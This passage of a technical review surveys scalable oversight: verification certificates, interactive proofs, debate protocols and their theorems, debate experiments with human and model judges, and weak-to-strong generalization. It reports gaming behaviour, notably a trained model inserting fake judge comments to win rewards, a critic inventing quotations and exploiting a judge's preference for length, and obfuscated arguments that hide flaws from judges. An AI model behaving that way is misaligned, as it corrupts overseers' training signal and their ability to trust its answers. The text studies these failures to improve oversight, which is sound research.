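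*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) turns this into a certificate that a developer publishes once and anyone can check without contacting the developer again. For an algorithm that uses no random numbers, the certificate is the list of answers to its queries, which takes up less than a megabyte for a million queries. Each user tests the certificate on data from their own setting. If it passes, the rule is valid for that setting, even if the developer's data came from somewhere else. Algorithms that use random numbers need extra cryptography, and their certificates are secure only against provers with limited computing time.

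These certificates save data but little computation. The user has to run through the whole algorithm again, so the checking time grows in proportion to the original running time. Ngo and Kim also show that statistical queries can't provide an efficient general method of PAC verification. A verifier can test k queries in one batch with about (log k)/ε² examples, but by Mutreja and Shafer's bound it needs at least about √d/ε² examples for a class of VC dimension d. The number of queries must therefore grow at least exponentially in √d. This holds for every such class and for a broad range of protocols.

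### Proving single answers

A rule that passes PAC verification may still be wrong on the one input an overseer cares about. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to prove to a fixed, hand-designed verifier that each of its answers is correct.

As a simple example of such a proof, suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21, and adds that 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 21 divides both numbers. The equation implies that any number that divides both must also divide 21, so no common divisor can be larger.

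Soundness here covers every input and every prover, so a badly trained model is no more likely than any other to get a wrong answer accepted. Training affects only how often the model proves its correct answers, which Amit and colleagues measure as an average over inputs. The main drawback for the overseer is therefore having to reject correct answers that the model fails to prove. But someone must first design a proof system for the task, and nobody knows how to do that for a question such as whether a piece of advice is good.

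Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, replace the hand-written verifier with a neural network that learns how to question the prover. In their main example, a strong system writes code for a task described partly in ordinary language, and a weaker, trusted system has to decide whether the code does what was asked. Formal verification tools don't apply because nobody can turn the whole description into a formal specification. The verifier instead learns from examples labelled correct or incorrect. Hammond and Adam-Day tested their protocols on a small graph problem like the one above and on checking code with language models.

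The form of the exchange limits what even ideal players could achieve. The verifier can check claims in NP if one prover sends a single message, and claims in PSPACE if they exchange messages over many rounds. If there are two provers that can't confer, it can check claims in NEXP, a still larger class whose proofs may be exponentially long. Trained networks may fall well short of these limits. Hammond and Adam-Day also examine an earlier training game in which the prover sends one message. They prove that a valid proof system need not be a best strategy for the verifier in this game, and that a best strategy need not give a valid proof system. Training that works perfectly could therefore still produce an unsound verifier.

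A learned verifier also loses the guarantee against every possible prover. Training usually minimises the average error, so a prover could still fool the verifier on some pieces of wrong code. Hammond and Adam-Day would prefer to minimise the worst error for safety-critical uses, but that error can be measured only over the cases in a data set. Some evidence suggests that training helps in practice. Hammond and Adam-Day report that in experiments by Kirchner and others (2024), honest provers became more accurate over several rounds of training, and verifiers became harder to fool.

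### Computations that consult a person

Some tasks include steps that only a person can judge. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes how Chen and co-authors (2026) handle such tasks with a single prover. They treat the task as a computation that occasionally asks a person for a judgment, which counts as correct by definition. The verifier is an efficient program that needs only a few of these judgments to catch a false claim.

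A few human judgments can't be enough to verify every computation of this kind. Suppose the task is to report whether any of 10,000 documents is harmful, and the prover claims that none is. If exactly one is harmful, a verifier that has a person read 100 of them has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Questioning the prover doesn't help, because it can answer as if the harmful document were harmless. A single-prover protocol therefore has to rely on some property of the task, for instance that no single judgment can change the result. If there were a second, opposing prover, the verifier could ask it to point out the harmful document.

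### A person as the verifier

In most of these protocols, the verifier has to be a program, because nobody could work through 10^14 answers or test a million averages by hand. People can design the program, label examples and make occasional judgments. They need to be able to trust the program to choose its questions at random and keep its choices secret.

Zhang and colleagues study reviews in which a person who sometimes makes mistakes checks a fixed claim defended by a language model. In each round, the reviewer picks something to check and the model supplies the details. The reviewer accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it as soon as one fails or the rounds run out. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim no matter how the model answers.

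Their example is a conference organiser who checks a schedule for conflicts. If the schedule violates one of its 200 requirements, a random check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the violation. Reducing the chance of missing it below 5 per cent takes 598 random checks, so checking all 200 requirements once would be quicker. If the schedule violates 20 requirements, 29 random checks are enough. Random checks save effort only when a false claim is wrong in many places.

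Mistakes make long reviews unreliable. Suppose the model always answers adequately and the organiser carries out each check correctly 99 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues' bound then guarantees that a schedule without conflicts passes 29 checks at least about 75 per cent of the time, but for 598 checks it guarantees only about 0.2 per cent. Mistakes can also hide a conflict. If a check exposes a violated requirement only 0.5 per cent of the time, and the organiser's 1 per cent of errors could all fall on that requirement, the check provides no guaranteed evidence.

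Some tasks allow much better checks. To test whether the matrices A and B multiply to give C, a reviewer can choose a random vector r of 0s and 1s and compare A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, so five checks, each with a new random vector, reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to at most about 3 per cent. For matrices with 100 rows and columns, the five checks take 150,000 multiplications, while the usual way of computing the product takes a million. In an example of this kind, Zhang and colleagues find that five checks meet their targets for both types of error, while direct multiplication with the same effort does not. They had to assume how much effort each check would take a person.

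Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on two sets of difficult questions, with a second language model as the reviewer instead of a person. Answers that this reviewer accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. Zhang and colleagues also describe a 2020 study by Saunders and others in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable. To use the theorems to decide how long a review should be, an overseer would first have to measure how often its reviewers make mistakes.

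## Checking answers by debate between two models

A second prover with the opposite goal can point out what a single prover conceals, such as the one harmful document among 10,000. Debate uses this by having two models argue against each other before a judge with less computing power, who picks the winner.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that people cannot judge directly. Two models each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each model for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting. In their small test, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of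 a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two debaters competed to convince it.

### Why a weak judge can decide PSPACE problems

For their theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. On its own, this algorithm can answer questions in P. If one model, Alice, gives it a solution to check, it can answer questions in NP. If a second model, Bob, may reply, it can determine whether Alice has a statement that withstands every possible reply. Each further turn lets it answer questions with one more layer of statement and reply.

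With polynomially many exchanges, the layers cover all of PSPACE, because every PSPACE problem is equivalent to a question about a game. The question is whether Alice has a first move such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a next move, and so on, so that a quick check succeeds at the end. If the answer is yes, Alice always has a move that keeps it yes, and if it is no, Bob always has a reply that keeps it no. The judge runs the check once, on the moves the two actually made, without examining the exponentially many other possible moves.

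Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes are below 2^100. She gives the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after 100 rounds the range contains a single number. The judge has done about 100 subtractions and now only has to test whether that number is prime.

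Interactive proofs with one prover can also verify answers to any problem in PSPACE, but they need a mathematically precise description of the whole computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem behind these proofs fails in general when the computation consults a black box, such as human judgment. Debate still works in that case because it narrows the dispute to a single step, which the judge can ask a person about.

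### A flaw that neither model can find

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half has the wrong count. For n-bit numbers, the fastest counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps, which is about 10^150 for n = 1,000.

That example is hard because neither debater can work out the answer. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described a more troubling case, in which both debaters know the answer and the honest one still can't win. The debate is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime, so Bob, the honest debater, knows that it has factors. Alice argues that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably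 say which, he could factor the number. If he guesses, Alice splits the range again, and the debate almost certainly ends on a small range that contains no factor.

Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. They don't think this one would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that a mistake in his own proof would be much easier to find than a factor. But they also ran debates between people about physics problems. For every problem they studied, it seemed possible to build an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one. The dishonest debater keeps adding sub-claims that are probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. After many steps, some of the sub-claims are false and help to support the wrong answer, but neither debater knows which ones.

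Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile. When Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two of them, they reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to side with the honest debater. If a conclusion depends on 60 independent steps all being right and the judge is 99 per cent sure of each, the judge should be only 55 per cent sure of the conclusion.

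Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only claims in MA, the class of claims with a short proof that a randomised polynomial-time verifier can check. If so, debate could still spare people most of the checking, but it couldn't establish claims whose proofs are too long for the debaters to go through.

### Writing out every step

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols that work within this limit. In the simplest one, Alice writes out the entire computation, including her prediction of every human judgment it relies on. Bob names one step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of T steps, each honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, while the number of questions put to people stays constant as T grows.

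This is called doubly-efficient debate because the honest debater and the judge are both efficient. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Bob can find any wrong step in the transcript by checking every step, and a correct transcript has no wrong step for him to name.

People don't always agree, so another version treats each human judgment as a probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that 75 per cent of people would say it has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice loses if the share who agree is too far from 75 per cent.

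Small errors in many judgments can add up to a large error in the final answer. The theorem therefore assumes that changing each judgment's probability by at most a small amount changes the final answer's probability by less than K times that amount, for some constant K. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 1,000 judgments all come out as "yes". If the probability of each "yes" drops from 100 to 99.9 per cent, the chance that all 1,000 are "yes" falls to 37 per cent, so K is at least 630. The number of questions people must answer grows as K². Even for K = 1, the constants in the published protocol imply that settling one disputed step takes about 20 million samples of human judgment, though a computer-checked version of the theorem uses different constants.

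The transcript may also be far too long. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* covers only computations that a person could check by reading every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model may reach an answer by a short route that only another model could judge, while the version people could judge is too long for any model to write out. The debaters would then have to expand only the disputed parts of the argument, as in the original proposal, and a dishonest debater could again hide a flaw in the parts nobody expands.

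### Betting on the sub-claims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the step-by-step expansion but gives Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into q sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each one is true, rather than find a false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim to expand and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. Her reward is proportional to Bob's error, but negative if she got the direction wrong. In the last round, a human judges whether the remaining sub-claim is true.

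Suppose there are five sub-claims and exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each an 80 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 80 per cent is too low, she gains 0.2 four times out of five and loses 0.8 otherwise, so her average gain is zero. If all five were true and she knew it, she would gain 0.2 every time. The payoffs therefore distinguish an argument that Alice knows to be sound from one whose flaw she can't find.

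The difference shrinks as the conclusion depends on more sub-claims. If 99 sub-claims must all be true, Bob can reject a true conclusion by saying that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His probability for each sub-claim is then off by only 1/99, so an honest Alice gains about 0.01.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a stability parameter ρ such that if each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For an argument that needs 99 sub-claims to all be true, ρ is 99. With d levels of sub-claims, an honest Alice who has a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. If Alice has only unstable arguments, she may lose even when her answer is true, but the instability doesn't help her win with a false answer.

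The proof shows that some Bob can give probabilities that Alice, on average, cannot tell from the truth. His computation may have to be larger than hers by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. That term is about 33,000 for five sub-claims, a billion for ten and 10^89 for 99, so each step can have only a few sub-claims. The proof constructs this Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities using the true answers. Nobody could do this in practice, so training would have to find a suitable Bob in some other way.

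The guarantee is also weaker than the one for doubly-efficient debate. It holds on average over questions, and it describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best response to it. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and became coauthors for the July 2026 revision.

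### Limiting how much a few sub-claims can matter

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, and no longer estimates anything.

Suppose Alice says that a modelling assumption is justified because most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Each paper is a sub-claim, and the conclusion is the majority vote. She says that two thirds of the papers support the assumption. If at most half do, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. Bob picks a paper at random from those she counted, so he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of picking a false sub-claim.

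If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single mistake overturns the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol lets him object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses immediately. Li and colleagues consider this a natural rule for fuzzy human judgments, because a conclusion that depends on one doubtful judgment among many deserves suspicion anyway.

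The measure of sensitivity here is fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to the stability parameter and shares its symbol, ρ. A set of sub-claims is critical if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every critical set must add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight is ρ.

Bob picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, the sub-claims she answered wrongly form a critical set, because correcting all of them would correct the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, even if he doesn't know which answers are wrong.

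If Alice counts 66 of 99 papers as support, at least 17 of the 66 must be false to overturn the majority. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 makes the total 66/17, or about 3.9. As the number of papers grows with the same proportion counted as support, ρ approaches 4.

The debate continues on the sub-claim Bob picked, which Alice splits into further sub-claims. After d levels, a person judges the last sub-claim. If the original answer is wrong, Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The table shows how the required resources grow at depth 3 with 99 sub-claims per step, rounding ρ to 4 in the first row.

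| What the conclusion requires | ρ | Minimum chance of finding a false sub-claim at each step | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority, when Alice says two thirds are true | 4 | 1/4 | 64 |
| A majority, when Alice says 50 are true | 50 | 1/50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 to be true | 99 | 1/99 | 970,299 |

Checking the whole tree would take 99³ = 970,299 judgments in every case. For the first row, if Alice's answer is wrong, she wins each debate with a probability of at most 63/64, so the chance that she wins 293 debates in a row is below 1 per cent. Each debate needs at most one human judgment. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so one loss is enough to reject her answer.

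Deep arguments still require many debates, about a million with ρ = 4 and ten levels. Alice must also be able to answer every sub-claim in her argument correctly, and Bob must calculate the weights. The weights are easy to calculate for a majority vote, but an arbitrary rule for combining 99 sub-claims could have too many critical sets to list.

Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters in this protocol, so it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. The guarantee holds for each question, not only on average. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than a method that relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium.

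They also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. Suppose ρ is at least 4 at every step of a three-level argument and the final sub-claims are all different. Bob and the judge together then need at least 52 answers from the black box to reach the right verdict 90 per cent of the time, even if they can see the whole argument from the start. In general, the number of answers needed grows in proportion to ρ^d, so the protocol is optimal up to a constant factor.

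This bound counts both the judgments people make and those Bob predicts for himself. If Bob can go through all 970,299 final sub-claims, he can name a false one and a person has to judge only that one, as in doubly-efficient debate. The bound therefore limits the total work of checking, most of which a model could do.

Getting below it would require some knowledge of how human judgment works, or perhaps a way to exploit Alice's limits. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which uses one prover instead of two, gives efficient proofs for black boxes with a particular algebraic structure, but human judgment is unlikely to have that structure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest in the prover-estimator paper that debaters could support mathematical sub-claims with machine-checked proofs and debate only the fuzzier ones. Proofs are a poor fit for the debate protocols because a single wrong step can invalidate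 a proof.

### Testing debate with real judges

The theorems take human judgment as the standard of truth, whether as fixed answers or probabilities. Real judges make systematic mistakes that a debater can learn to exploit. Most of the recent experiments test this with short exchanges about a whole answer, without splitting it into levels of sub-claims.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treat oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger model. They measured how performance in four games depends on general ability, expressed as an Elo rating. They then used the fitted curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points, with intermediate stages where useful, in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. The estimate was 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for the deception game Mafia,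 10.0 per cent for finding backdoors in code and 9.4 per cent for a war game. The debate figure is well above the 9 per cent or so that a chess player can expect to score against an opponent rated 400 points higher, but debate would still fail almost half the time, and the estimates fell further for stronger systems.

Debate could also provide the reward signal for training a stronger model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied a setup in which a strong model proposed an answer and a weaker one judged whether it was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a program can check. In the baseline, called consultancy, the proposer also argued for its answer. In debate, a second copy of the strong model agreed or disagreed with the answer and argued its case too.

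Macro-F1, the measure used to score the judges, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat the mistake.

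According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairs that didn't benefit. They acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on debate. Letting the models rebut each other made no measurable difference, so a single critique was enough.

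These models had no training in debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The rewards came from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The same model learned to play both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who attacks the solution. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

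When Alice trained without Bob, her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob, and about 90 per cent of her solutions contained them before training was a third complete. When Bob took part, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. Her best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with Bob, 72.6 per cent without him and 77.3 per cent when she trained on the correct answers. Bob improved her best accuracy only slightly, but preventing the later decline matters more in practice, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

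Debate worked only with restrictions on Bob. Without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues used limits of up to 150 words. They think models will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. They report that in a similar experiment by Wells and others (2026), Alice also became more accurate, but Bob learned to win with spurious criticisms.

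Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from Alice's solution. The judge did better when Alice could reply, and Alice's accuracy almost matched what it had been with the normal judge and no reply.

In a further test, they rewarded Bob for convincing the normal judge of the truth, whether Alice was right or wrong. Bob improved slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions. The theorems leave out this difficulty, because in them the judge always recognises a false step once Bob has led it there.

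People may respond to arguments differently from models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 judgments by non-experts on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. In a comparison group, participants questioned a single model that argued for one of the two statements. The table also shows how well several models judged debates when the researchers gave them no prior beliefs.

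| Judge | Format | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People | One model arguing | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3 | 47.5 |

The only statistically significant changes were the improvements for people reading debates and for GPT-5.2, and the decline for Gemma. The paper's title is too sweeping, because GPT-5.2 did benefit. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also benefited in another test, in which the researchers told the models to start from a true or false belief. People improved more than any model in the table, but their accuracy started below 50 per cent and they were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. After the debate,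 every model except Gemma was more accurate than people.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. The models' training data probably included most of the relevant facts, whereas the participants had not encountered them. Carro and colleagues also suspect that Claude Sonnet 4 was too close in ability to the debaters to gain much from debate, and that the small open models were too weak to assess the arguments. The statements were fairly simple factual claims that no domain expert had checked, so the results may not apply to the long chains of reasoning that researchers designed debate for.

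Combining several people's verdicts worked better than relying on one. When participants voted after reading the debate, with more weight for more confident votes, group accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the debate with each other before giving a final answer made almost no difference.

In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8 per cent of the time and a wrong one 17.7 per cent of the time. Carro and colleagues note that this could challenge the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas, most clearly in panels of seven, where judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time.

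## What a model learns from a weaker supervisor

In weak-to-strong training, the overseer only labels examples instead of judging arguments. The overseer is the supervisor, and the stronger model that trains on its labels is the student. A student that copied the labels perfectly would copy every mistake, so the method is useful only if the student departs from its supervisor where the supervisor is wrong.

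### The 2023 experiments

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea with small models in the role of the human supervisor. They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on the results. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

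(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 70 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A term that rewards confident predictions |
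| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the models were close in size | Intermediate models |
| Predicting which chatbot responses people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the task's text, without labels |

The confidence term rewards the student for making confident predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. The chess experiments used bootstrapping, in which a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which supervises the next, and so on. Bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on preferences.

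The results were weakest for modeling human preferences, the task closest to alignment. Developers use these models to train chatbots, and Burns and colleagues concluded that this kind of training will probably work poorly for superhuman models unless the methods improve.

Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. When the two models were far apart in size, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on language tasks and 5 on preferences, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

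In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests with GPT-2 and Pythia models, which learned to pick the less harmful of two responses. Students with better supervisors performed better. Larger students' stated confidence tended to match their accuracy less well, which matters if an overseer uses that confidence to decide which answers to check.

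### Random mistakes and patterned mistakes

A student can outdo its supervisor easily if the mistakes are random. Write labels as +1 and −1, and suppose each is wrong with probability η, independently of the input. For any function φ of the input,

E[noisy label × φ(x)] = (1 − 2η) E[correct label × φ(x)].

With 30 per cent of labels wrong, every correlation shrinks to 40 per cent of its size. A learner that uses statistical queries can correct for this by dividing by 0.4. It needs about 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many examples for the same accuracy, but it learns the same rule as it would from correct labels.

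Real supervisors make mistakes that depend on the input, so two supervisors with the same error rate can be very different teachers. Suppose the right answer is the majority vote of five secret bits in a 1,000-bit string. Supervisor A knows the answer but gets 31.25 per cent of labels wrong at random. Supervisor B reports the parity of the same five bits, which matches their majority vote on 68.75 per cent of strings, so B is as accurate as A.

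In A's labels, each secret bit has a correlation of 0.14 with the label and every other bit has none, so about 5,000 examples are enough to identify all five. B's labels are a parity, so they have no such correlations. A learner that gets only averages accurate to 0.01 may need more than 800 million queries to find the right set of five bits among about 8 trillion, by the elimination argument for parities. Gaussian elimination would still work, but if B also flipped 10 per cent of its labels at random, the student would have to learn a sparse noisy parity.

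The example shows only that an error rate alone can't guarantee anything about the student. Nobody would expect a real supervisor to behave like B.

In agnostic learning, the supervisor's mistakes can follow any pattern, and learning is hard even for simple classes. A halfspace is easy to learn from clean data, but Guruswami and Raghavendra proved in 2006 that when some halfspace fits 99 per cent of the labels, finding one that fits even 51 per cent is NP-hard. This is a worst-case result for learners that must output a halfspace. It rules out a general guarantee but doesn't imply that typical supervisors make such damaging mistakes.

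Even random labelling mistakes can make learning computationally harder. *More Supervision, Less Computation* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2016) studies how to detect whether two groups of inputs have different averages when only a few features differ and some labels are random. Suppose 100 of 10,000 features differ and there are 5,000 examples. If at least 83 per cent of the labels are right, efficient query algorithms can detect differences as small as any method can, ignoring constant factors. If only 65 per cent are right, these algorithms need a signal about 3.3 times as strong as the theoretical minimum.

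More labels can sometimes make up for poor ones, even when the mistakes have a pattern that the student could copy. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a case where the supervisor does barely better than chance and the student could reproduce its rule exactly. With too few of the supervisor's labels, the student guesses at random. With enough of them, its error on new examples approaches zero, even though it fits every training label, including the wrong ones. The student succeeds because the direction that determines the correct label stands out more in its features than in the supervisor's. The supervisor's labels contain a weak signal about that direction, and the student's features amplify it.

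### Stopping before the student copies the mistakes

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student can beat its supervisor without pretraining. Both are two-layer networks in which the first layer keeps its random starting values and only the output weights train. The supervisor has few hidden units and fits the correct labels as well as those units allow. The student has far more units, starts with an output of zero, and trains only on the supervisor's labels.

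For a very wide student, the output after training time t is

student(x) = sum over i of (1 − e^(−ψ_i t)) c_i e_i(x).

The functions e_i are perpendicular patterns, c_i is the amount of pattern i in the supervisor's output, and ψ_i is the speed at which the student learns that pattern. By the time the student has learned 99 per cent of one pattern, it has learned only 4.5 per cent of a pattern it learns a hundred times more slowly. If the target consists of fast patterns and the supervisor's mistakes are spread over many slow ones, a student that stops training early learns most of the target and few of the mistakes, but one that trains for unlimited time copies the supervisor completely, including the mistakes.

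The same formula limits the gain, because training can only shrink the supervisor's components. If the target is scaled so that its average square is 1, and L is the supervisor's average squared error, then the average square of the supervisor's output is 1 − L, since the supervisor is the best fit its units allow. The student's output is no larger, so its root-mean-square size is at least 1 − √(1 − L) below the target's. The student's average squared error is at least the square of that gap, which is more than L²/4. Medvedev and colleagues prove a sharper bound of (3/4)L². If the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's is at least 0.0075.

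The L²/4 bound also holds for a chain of such students, each training the next, because each step can only shrink the output further. It doesn't hold for a student that starts with pretrained output weights, because those weights add to what the supervisor provides. The models in the chess experiments were pretrained, so the bound doesn't apply to them.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show when a student can reach the limit. They use formulas that approximate the random networks and assume the approximation becomes exact as the input dimension grows, which matches their simulations. For a linear target on 100-dimensional inputs and a supervisor with 10,000 units, the supervisor's error is about 1/100, and a student that stops training at the right time reaches about 1/10,000, ignoring constant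 factors.

Such large gains require a target that the supervisor can represent well. If 5 per cent of the target, measured by its average square, lies in patterns far beyond the supervisor's capacity, the student's error stays at about 5 per cent or more no matter when training stops. The student can correct the supervisor's errors in the rest of the target, but it can't recover those patterns. Another problem is that different components of a target may need different stopping times. By the time the student has learned a slower component, it may have copied mistakes that it avoided while learning a faster one.

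### What the student adds

In some cases, the student only corrects a poor choice in the supervisor's training. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse ridge regression, which fits a linear rule with a penalty on large weights to stop it from following noise too closely. They prove that a student can beat its supervisor in this way only if the supervisor's penalty was too small.

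Suppose the supervisor has twice as many examples as input features, and the noise is as strong as the signal. The best penalty is then 0.5. A supervisor that uses 0.1 has an error of 0.60, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1 and unavoidable noise doesn't count. If a student trains on an unlimited number of new inputs labelled by this supervisor, the student's own penalty shrinks all of the supervisor's weights by the same factor. Shrinking them by 35 per cent reduces the error to 0.44. With a penalty of 0.5, the supervisor would have had an error of 0.41, and no student of this kind could have improved on that.

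When the student has fewer examples than input features, it loses some of the information in its supervisor's rule. It can then outperform the supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was far enough from the best value and the student's own penalty is within a certain range.

A student can beat even a well-tuned supervisor if its training builds in more information about the form of the answer. In their second setting, Moniri and Hassani penalise some of the student's weights more than others. If these penalties suit the task, for instance because of better pretraining, they suppress mistakes that a uniform penalty would leave in place.

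Their third setting is closer to fine-tuning a language model. The target has an easy component specific to the task and a hard one that many tasks share. The supervisor can learn only the easy component. The student learns that component from the supervisor's labels and keeps the hard one from pretraining. Unlike the students in the random-feature networks, it ends up with something its supervisor could never represent.

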